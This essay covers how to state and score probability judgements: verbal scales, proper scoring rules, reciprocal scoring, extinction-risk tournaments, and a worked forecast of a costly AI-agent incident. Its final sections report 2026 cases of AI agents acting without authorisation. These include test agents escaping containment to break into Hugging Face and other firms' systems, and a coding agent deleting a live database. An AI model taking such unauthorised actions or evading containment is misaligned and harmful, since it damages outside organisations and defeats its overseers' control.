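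The UK government avoids percentages because they can make a judgement look more precise than it is, and most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. That worry is reasonable for "63%" but much less so for "55% to 75%", because the range shows how imprecise the judgement is. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers out of ten beside its words for likelihood. Its staff resisted at first, fearing that readers would think someone had calculated the figures, but they got used to it.

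Writers may also prefer words for less good reasons. Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Words are easier to produce and harder to prove wrong afterwards. In the 1970s, a director of the Defense Intelligence Agency wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages, as weather forecasters did. Yet in a recent study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the forecasts that mentioned a probability expressed it in words.

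### How words hint at what to do

The choice of probability words can influence a decision even when people take the words to mean the same probability. In an experiment described by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would work as when they read that its success was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. "Some possibility" draws attention to reasons why the treatment might work, and "quite uncertain" to reasons why it might not.

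Kent noticed this problem in his own table. A government needs to know if there is a 30% chance that an enemy has built a new weapon, but an analyst who follows the table and calls this "improbable" will sound as if the government can stop worrying. Writing "there is a 30% chance that they have built it" avoids this and lets the government compare 30% with its own threshold for acting.

Numbers can also be slanted. People react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both figures.

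Kent complained about "apparently" and "it seems" because the writer doesn't say to whom it seems so or why. He thought "reportedly" was worse, since some reports are almost certainly true and others are almost certainly nonsense. Combining cautious phrases is confusing too. On Kent's scale, "we believe" and "likely" both mean 75%, so someone who took "we believe it is likely" literally would multiply them and get 56%, when the writer almost always means 75%.

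### A template

A written judgement should let readers check what the forecaster means and why she thinks it. These are the parts it needs.

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Event | What must happen, and who or what will decide whether it did |
| Deadline | The last date on which it counts |
| Conditions | What the estimate assumes will happen first |
| Baseline | What the probability is being compared with |
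| Number or range | The probability in figures, with both ends if it is a range |
| Confidence | How good the evidence is, in a separate sentence |
| Main reasons | The few considerations that affect the estimate most |
| What would change it | Findings that would move the estimate, and in which direction |

Suppose a draft report contains the sentence "There is a real possibility that AI could soon cause a major blackout." With invented figures, the forecaster could replace it with this:

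> If a power company serving at least 10 million people lets an AI system switch lines without human approval by the end of 2028, there is a 2% to 8% chance that such a system causes a major blackout by the end of 2032. A major blackout is one that leaves at least 1 million people without power for 24 hours, and the official investigation will determine the cause. The whole range is above the 1% chance at which installing a manual override would be worth the cost. Our confidence is low, because nobody has run such a system for long. Large blackouts usually need several failures at once, which keeps the estimate down, but a single system that controls many substations could make the same mistake at all of them. We would lower the estimate after three years of use without a serious error, and raise it if the system did not hand back control when ordered to in a test.

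The 1% comes from the cost-loss rule, assuming that the override costs 20 million, a blackout would cost 2 billion and the override would always prevent it. The company can therefore decide to install the override without knowing whether the risk is 2% or 8%, because both are above 1%. A government planning for blackouts also needs to estimate the chance that a company gives an AI system this much control. If that chance is 50%, the chance that a company does so and a blackout follows is 1% to 4%.

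The forecaster has left out terms such as "unlikely". On the American scale, her range of 2% to 8% falls partly under "almost no chance" and partly under "very unlikely", so either term would misstate it. If her employer insists on a term, she should name the scale and keep the numbers beside the term.

The new version is much longer than the original, and people will quote only part of it. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office printed across the tables in red that nobody should use them without the written warnings, in case someone separated the two. Few forecasters can do that, but they can put the condition, event, deadline and number in one sentence, as in the example. A newspaper that prints only that sentence will then still report the judgement correctly.

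## Testing the judgement

Suppose the power company does let an AI system switch its lines, and 2032 ends without a major blackout. The forecaster who put the chance at 2% to 8% may feel she was right. But a colleague who said 0.1% will feel the same, and so will another who said 30%, since he didn't expect a blackout either.

We can measure how far the outcome favours one forecast over another by dividing the probabilities they gave to what happened. This likelihood ratio needs single numbers, so suppose she gave a blackout a 5% chance. She then gave no blackout a 95% chance, while the colleague who said 0.1% gave it 99.9% and the one who said 30% gave it 70%. The outcome favours 0.1% over 5% by a ratio of 1.05, and 5% over 30% by a ratio of 1.36, neither of which should change anyone's mind much.

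A blackout would have been much stronger evidence than no blackout, because it would have been 50 times as likely if the true probability was 5% than if it was 0.1%. When an event that someone called very improbable happens even once, that is strong evidence against the judgement, whereas the event not happening barely supports it. A single outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

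### Scoring many forecasts

With more forecasts, we can grade a forecaster using a scoring rule. The most common one is the Brier score,

(f − x)²,

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happened and −ln(1 − f) if it didn't. Lower is better for both. Here is how two people would score on three forecasts of rain.

| Day | Rain? | Ann's forecast | Brier | Log | Ben's forecast | Brier | Log |
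|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Tuesday | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Wednesday | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Average | | | 0.29 | 0.88 | | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Ann was closer on Monday and Tuesday, but her confident mistake on Wednesday gives her the worse average under both rules. Ben did about as well as someone who says 50% every day, who would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

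Both rules are "proper", meaning a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her real credence. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and we grade her by the plain gap between forecast and outcome. If she says 70%, she expects an average gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100%, she expects only 0.3, so exaggerating improves her expected score. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, she expects 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.3 for saying 100%, so she does better by reporting her real credence.

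The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If something happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinitely bad log score, and her average stays infinitely bad however well she forecasts later.

To measure calibration, we group forecasts by the probability given and compare each group's probability with how often its events happened. This takes more data than people expect. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, there is about a 30% chance that either five or fewer or nine or more of them happen.

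A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose a train is late on 20 of 100 mornings. One commuter says 20% every morning. Another says 10% on 80 mornings, of which 8 turn out late, and 60% on the other 20, of which 12 turn out late. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell a bad morning from a good one. The Brier score separates these abilities:

average Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

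The uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and does not depend on the forecasts. Resolution measures how far the groups' actual rates differ from the base rate. The commuter who always says 20% has zero resolution, so he scores 0.16. For the other commuter, resolution is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, so she scores 0.12. Because the uncertainty differs between sets of questions, we shouldn't compare one person's score on easy questions with another's on hard ones.

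### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose one forecaster says 70% about each of a series of independent events, another says 30%, and 70% is right. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 7/3, and each one that doesn't happen multiplies them by 3/7. The logarithm of those odds is the gap between the two forecasters' total log scores. If p is the right probability and q is the rival's, the gap grows on average, with each forecast, by

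p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For 70% against 30%, the gap grows by an average of 0.34 per forecast. Odds of 20 to 1 require a gap of ln 20, or 3.0, so reaching them takes about 9 forecasts. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

| Right probability | Rival's forecast | Forecasts needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 9 |
| 60% | 50% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 445 |
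| 0.01% | 0.1% | 4,470 |

The average gap reaches ln 20 at these numbers, but a particular test may take more or fewer events, depending on luck. If the right probability is 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that none of the 445 events happens, which would give odds of 56 to 1 in favour of 0.1%. If one or more happen, the odds fall below 6 to 1.

The events must also be independent. If a forecaster correctly doubts that a new virus will spread in each of 40 countries, her forecasts don't count as 40 independent successes, because they all concern the same virus. Nobody has 445 independent cases that resemble human extinction, so we can test forecasts of it only by testing the same people or methods on other events.

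### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this kind of test can't work for very small risks. Forecasters F and G each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

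Forecasters F and G differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, where F is slightly better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F scores better than G. It takes so many because luck makes both their average scores vary far more than this small difference does. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates tiny risks.

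These numbers are large mainly because F and G were given different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical forecasts for everything above 1%. By a rough calculation, F would then have a 95% chance of the better log score after about 1,100 questions with true probabilities below 1%. If only one question in a hundred is of that kind, they would need about 110,000 in total, but someone who asks only about rare events can skip the other 99%. If the events G puts at 1% are really one-in-a-million events, about 300 of them will usually be enough, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

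So the thought experiment shows that such exaggeration can't be detected from an ordinary track record, though it may still be detectable in other ways. A record of 200 questions spread evenly over the scale contains about two that could distinguish F from G. A forecaster's success with elections and oil prices is therefore almost no evidence about whether her "1%" should have been "one in a million".

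It also doesn't show that anyone does exaggerate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that scores are, by contrast, extremely sensitive to underestimates, since a forecaster's score never recovers if she gives 0% to something that happens. But this exposes an underestimate only once such an event has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of one in a million to each of 100 events that actually have a 1 in 1,000 chance. There is a 90% chance that none of them happens, and she will then score slightly better than someone who correctly said 1 in 1,000.

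Narayanan and Kapoor think this lopsided penalty gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the high end of her range. They acknowledge in a note that, strictly, a proper score rewards her for reporting the mean. If she thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, she should report about 0.5%. They suspect that "true belief" means something closer to the median, but the mean is correct for a single credence, as explained earlier.

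A test on 1,100 rare events would not answer another of their objections. The events might include lightning strikes, dam failures and lottery wins, and someone who estimates their probabilities well may have no special insight into AI.

### Early indicators

A forecaster can test her judgement before the outcome is known by naming an earlier event and writing down in advance how it would change her estimate. The blackout forecaster said she would raise hers if the AI system failed to hand back control when ordered to in a test. Suppose she thinks that half of the systems that will cause a blackout would fail this test, compared with a tenth of the others. A failure would then have a likelihood ratio of 5 and raise her estimate from 5% to 21%, while a pass would lower it to 2.8%. Fixing these numbers beforehand makes it harder for her to explain away a result she dislikes.

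Nobody has checked the ratio of 5, so she can correctly predict how often systems fail the test and still be wrong about what a failure means. A company that knows which test people are watching can also train its system to pass it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) lists "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" among the reasons that forecasting tournaments, as usually run, provide little information about existential risk.

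An indicator can settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different results. If an optimist and a pessimist both think there is a 60% chance that an AI system passes a particular exam by 2028, the result gives us no reason to trust one more than the other. They should look for a result that one expects and the other doesn't, though they may struggle to find one if they disagree only about the distant future.

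### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts let people test parts of a forecaster's reasoning separately, but each one can be scored only if its condition is met. If she makes 100 forecasts that each depend on a condition with a 5% chance of being met, she can expect to score about five of them.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without a government mask mandate. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster might expect more deaths with a mandate even if she is sure that masks save lives.

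This effect can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and a mask mandate would cut deaths by a tenth, from 400,000 to 360,000 in a severe wave and from 100,000 to 90,000 in a mild one. Suppose also that a mandate has an 80% chance of being imposed in a severe wave and a 20% chance in a mild one. The expected number of deaths is then 306,000 given a mandate and 160,000 given none. Both forecasts are right, but anyone who treats the difference between them as the mandate's effect will wrongly conclude that it nearly doubles deaths.

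Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the government introduces the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. A minister needs to know what would happen in that case. But if the government doesn't introduce the policy, there is no outcome to score the forecast against.

### Checks for coherence

A forecaster can find some mistakes without knowing the outcome. Her estimates for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and her estimates over different periods should also be consistent. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over the next 5 years implies a 36% chance over 10 years and about 67% over 25.

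*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used the compounding formula to check forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear weapons and national borders. The forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but most of those who gave at least 10% for the first 5 years gave less than the formula implied for 10 and 25 years. They seem to have stuck too close to their first answer. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons came closest to the formula and were also more accurate than other forecasters on that subject.

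This gives some reason to expect coherent forecasters to do better, but coherence is weak evidence for any particular forecast. Someone who gives every disaster a 0% chance over every period is coherent. And an estimate that doesn't fit the formula may be right if the risk is changing. For example, a country might be unlikely to build a bomb in the next five years because its reactor won't be ready until the sixth.

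### Running the method on past cases

A forecaster can test her method on old questions, using only what people knew at the time. If she estimates the risk of a new technology from a set of reference classes, for example, she can check what those classes would have implied for technologies of the 1950s. She gets results immediately, but she already knows how nuclear power and supersonic airliners turned out, and may choose classes that fit those outcomes. Testing an AI forecaster this way has a similar problem, because it may have learned the outcomes in training.

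Grading forecasts that people wrote down at the time is safer, but often difficult. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes one from 1980 that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. That is easy to check against the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But many old forecasts are too vague to judge. For others, the necessary information is secret or hard to find, or the agency that used to collect it has stopped. The forecasts we can still grade tend to concern things that governments measure steadily for decades, so they are not a fair sample.

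A method can also do well on past cases and still fail on the new question. The test includes only cases that someone survived to record, and most of them will have closer precedents than the new question does.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for getting close to the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, her best guess about their median is her best guess about the truth.

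Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million, but they could also all answer 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work at all. In each case, nobody would gain by being the only one to change. Giving a low-effort answer stops being a good strategy if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard, and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer.

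There are other ways to do well without telling the truth. A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic can expect to score better by copying its optimism, and by ignoring an important article that nobody else has read. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups, so that other people are likely to find the article too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Friends in opposite groups could also agree on their answers, so the organisers have to keep membership secret.

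In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly promised some of them prizes for being close to the outcome, and others prizes for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had the same chance of a prize whatever they answered. The first two groups were more accurate than the third. Those two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, but the people predicting the panel did slightly worse on a measure that used their whole range of estimates.

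This is good evidence that the promise of a reciprocal reward makes people try harder. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened, so the target was tied to real outcomes. When both groups only predict each other, nobody's reward depends on the facts. The test also covered less than four weeks.

A second study came closer to how people would use the method. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly rated forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American deaths from COVID-19, first without any new policy and then with each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly (correlation 0.83). Together, the teams expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, and a later study of European regions found that such limits were among the least effective measures. They also expected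 a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

The forecasts that could be checked against events were much too low. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021, but the United States reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. So two groups that never communicated can agree closely and make the same large mistake, presumably because they read the same models and news. Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had not always reported their exact beliefs.

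Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that reciprocal scoring can help with extinction from AI. The method works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth, and they think there is too little evidence for people to uncover. They add that once a tournament has published its medians, people in the next one can start from those figures and adjust them slightly, so estimates might converge without anyone having learned anything.

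### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used several of these substitutes together in its 2022 tournament. From June to October, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly in those fields. They made forecasts, explained them in writing and then tried to persuade each other. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

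This tournament produced the medians already mentioned for extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, experts gave 6% and superforecasters 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests the estimates partly reflect each person's general outlook.

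Few people changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. One participant recalls spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten the details. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less innocent explanation, which is that people look for evidence that supports their existing view, and do so more freely when the outcome is too distant to embarrass them.

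In support of this, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern would also make sense if the danger really is decades away. Either way, if the most and least worried people expect much the same from the next few years, early indicators will give us little reason to prefer one group's view of 2100.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of extinction risk. This may not be evidence for the lower estimates, even though predicting others well was supposed to be a sign of reliability, because people often assume that others think as they do. When most participants give low estimates, someone who also gives a low estimate will guess theirs well without knowing more about AI.

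The experts were also an unusual group. According to comments on the announcement, about 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the opinion of the AI experts who joined and stayed, and other AI experts may think differently.

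### How the early questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, which the institute analysed in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

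| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these were four independent events, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Each result alone favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

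Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, so they weren't cautious about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

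Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate in their own fields as the superforecasters, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did no better than a formula that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

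The institute checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-run risk and found that they didn't. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This rules out the simple argument that we should believe superforecasters about extinction because they are better at forecasting. It doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to such questions, since the participants were close in accuracy and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. More answers are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

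In 2026, the institute reported forecasts of AI progress from a new panel of experts and superforecasters, and said that recent test scores suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating that progress. A second error in the same direction makes bad luck a less likely explanation and is a good reason to raise forecasts of AI's abilities. It is a weaker reason to raise the estimated probability of extinction, which also depends on whether people can control the systems, something neither the old tests nor the new ones measure.

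### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

The forecasts Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 are among the few whose outcomes researchers have been able to wait for. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of about 20 countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

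| Average Brier score | Specialists | Others | Always giving the overall base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| National borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The specialists in nuclear weapons did clearly better than other educated people, and they did so without predicting danger everywhere. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, and as the forecast period grew longer, accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

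These results count against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the forecasters an easy test, because they chose things that change slowly, in a calm period of history. Only a few people took part. The forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% one, let alone from one in a million.

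Tetlock also asked in 1997 how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the specialists gave an average of 11% and the others gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but the likelihood ratio in their favour is only 0.89/0.82, or 1.09. An attack in the first ten years would have given them the worse scores, especially under the log rule. Tetlock and colleagues recommend that rule for catastrophes because it heavily penalises people who dismiss something that then happens. For the whole century to 2097, the specialists gave 40% and the others 42%, so it makes almost no difference which group one trusts over that period.

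## One judgement worked from start to finish

Will a single incident in which an AI agent acts outside its authorisation cause at least 1 billion US dollars in damage before 1 January 2030? An AI agent is a language model or similar system that can carry out commands on a computer as well as answer questions. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. None of these incidents is known to have cost close to a billion dollars.

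Suppose a forecaster takes up the question at the end of November 2026, with about three years left until the deadline.

### What would count

She borrows some of her criteria from *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold.

- The agent must be able to execute commands or code, and must do something that its instructions or access rules did not allow.
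- The agent's own action must cause the damage. An action that a person approved does not count, and neither does an attack by someone who set up the agent to do harm.
- A connected series of actions is one incident, however many agents and victims it involves.
- Damage means repair costs, lost business and compensation within twelve months, in 2026 dollars. Falls in share prices do not count.
- An official investigation or audited accounts settle the amount. Otherwise, she takes the median of the estimates that independent firms publish by the end of 2030, and the answer is no if there are fewer than two.

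The last rule matters because estimates of large losses differ so much. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects published estimates for 24 costly cyber incidents. For MOVEit, a mass theft of data in 2023, the estimates range from $1 billion to $15.8 billion.

She tries the criteria on two real cases. In April 2026, a coding agent that was supposed to be working in a test environment deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software firm. The agent wasn't authorised to do that, so the incident would count if it was expensive enough. A month earlier, an agent at Meta gave an employee bad advice, and acting on it exposed sensitive data to other staff for almost two hours. That incident wouldn't count, because a person made the change.

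By "likely", she means a probability above 50%.

### An estimate from the record so far

She assumes that agents came into wide use in January 2025. The date is debatable, since Fortune (2025) reported in March of that year that the market was becoming saturated and that nobody knew what an agent was. About two years have passed without a billion-dollar incident, and three remain.

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of at least one in the next three years, and Jeffreys's version gives 34%. But both rules start from a 50% chance for 2025 alone, which is as implausible here as it was for AGI, so she follows Davidson and chooses the first-year chance herself. She assumes 1 in 20, which gives

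3/(20 + 2 + 3 − 1) = 12.5%.

Two clean years have hardly affected this figure, so it mostly restates her assumption.

### An estimate from billion-dollar cyber incidents

Of Johansmeyer's 24 incidents since 1998, 22 cost at least $1 billion in 2025 dollars. Six of those 22 happened in the last ten years, or 0.6 a year. That rate is too low for this question because he counts only incidents with many victims. As The Loop explains, this leaves out the $1.4 billion loss at the credit agency Equifax. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 of the largest cyber losses from 2015 to 2019. Five of them reached $1 billion, or one a year, which is the rate she uses.

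A different calculation would have given her about 20 events a year costing more than $1 billion. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) puts the number of significant security incidents at about 3,000 a quarter, or 12,000 a year, and *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) finds that 0.17% of the events in its database cost more than $1 billion. Applying that percentage to 12,000 incidents gives about 20, but nobody has counted anywhere near that many. The likely reason is that large losses get into a database more easily than small ones, so the 0.17% doesn't apply to all 12,000 incidents.

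She also needs the share of such incidents that agents will cause by acting outside their authorisation, and nobody has measured it. According to IBM (2026), one in four malicious breaches involved AI, but those are attacks by people, which her criteria exclude. The consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2028 a quarter of companies' breaches would be traced to abuse of AI agents, which again mostly means people misusing them.

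Five of the six recent billion-dollar incidents were attacks. The other was an accident, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024. If agents cause about a third of the accidents and almost none of the attacks, they cause roughly 5% of all these incidents. She assumes 5%, so she expects 1 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 incidents caused by agents in three years. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14%.

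### An estimate from smaller incidents

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it has a reason to find many cases, but plenty of companies don't disclose theirs. She assumes that the cases cover about two years and that 1 in 20 cost at least $1 million, which gives about five cases of that size a year.

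To get from $1 million to $1 billion, she needs to know how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to find more than 150 cyber incidents with several victims, and fitted a power law in which incidents ten times larger are 5.5 times rarer. (The paper prints the exponent as −1.74, but the 5.5 follows from −0.74.) *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) had found that thefts of personal data become about five times rarer with each tenfold increase in size.

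Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold steps, which makes incidents 5.5³, or about 166, times rarer. Five incidents a year at $1 million therefore become one every 33 years at $1 billion, which gives a 9% chance of at least one $1 billion incident in three years.

Henderson and colleagues measured size by the number of victims, so she checks their figure of 5.5 against losses in dollars. In the database where 0.17% of losses exceeded $1 billion, 5% exceeded $10 million and 1.4% exceeded $100 million. Losses over $1 billion were therefore 29 times rarer than losses over $10 million, reassuringly close to the 30 times expected from two tenfold steps at 5.5 each. But losses became 3.6 times rarer in the first step and 8.2 times rarer in the second, so the largest losses may be rarer than a power law implies. Henderson and colleagues also found that a lognormal curve fitted their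 data very slightly better than the power law, though not by enough to prefer it.

The causes may differ too. PocketOS lost one firm's data, which its cloud provider later recovered. A billion-dollar incident would probably have to spread to many companies or stop a very large one from working.

### An estimate from steps

Futurism reports in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* that mistaken changes by an AI coding tool caused at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business in 2025. The forecaster therefore gives high probabilities to the early steps. Each figure is her own assumption about the period to the end of 2029, given that the steps above it happen.

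| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies let agents change systems whose failure could cost $1 billion | 95% | 95% |
| Agents take harmful unauthorised actions in some of these systems | 80% | 76% |
| On at least one occasion, backups, access limits and staff fail to contain the damage | 30% | 23% |
| The damage reaches $1 billion | 40% | 9.1% |
| Investigators trace it to the agent, and the published loss meets the criteria | 80% | 7.3% |

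An agent that a laboratory is still training or testing could also do the damage. She gives a 20% chance that such an agent seriously disrupts an outside organisation, a 10% chance that the loss then reaches $1 billion, and a 90% chance that the incident meets the criteria. Multiplying these gives 1.8%. She treats the two routes as independent, which brings the total to 9%.

Her four estimates are now 12.5%, 14%, 9% and 9%. They rest on different models, and she doesn't know which is best, so she takes their mean, 11%. Weighting them differently would make little difference. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the assumptions behind all four.

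### Adjusting for what the laboratories disclosed in 2026

She deliberately left the laboratories' disclosures out of those estimates. In the most serious incident, in July, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then reviewed its agents' other activity. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Australia's prime minister accused OpenAI's agents of hacking into the national health insurance system in June, and the Australian Senate called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify.

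Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, then found a fourth that its AI-assisted search had missed.

Anthropic, Google and Meta all traced their incidents to test environments that someone had wrongly left connected to the internet. After one such case, the others add little, so she gives the three companies' disclosures a combined likelihood ratio of 1.25. If she instead counted a separate warning for each of the four companies, and gave each warning a ratio of 2, together they would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability from 11% to 66%.

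OpenAI's agents are stronger evidence, because they got around restrictions meant to contain them. She thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing something like this by now if a billion-dollar incident is coming before 2030, and a 40% chance if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 2. She doesn't count the 100 notifications separately, because they come from the same company's agents and many probably have the same causes. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that it has found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

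Companies are also responding. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported in late November that some American banks were restricting their own agents. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how PocketOS's cloud provider responded to the deletion there by making all deletions through the same channel reversible for 48 hours. Companies would probably react somewhat like this whether or not a disaster was coming, so she gives these responses a ratio of 0.8.

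The combined ratio is 1.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 2. It raises the odds from 0.124 to 0.247, which is a probability of 20%.

### Which input matters most

She changes one input at a time and recalculates the final answer.

| Input | Basis | Value used | Values tried | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of wide use of agents | Assumed | January 2025 | January 2023 | 19% |
| Chance of a billion-dollar incident in the first year | Assumed | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 | 17% to 23% |
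| Billion-dollar cyber incidents a year | Sourced, then rounded | 1 | 0.6 to 2 | 18% to 25% |
| Agents' share of them | Assumed | 5% | 1% to 15% | 15% to 28% |
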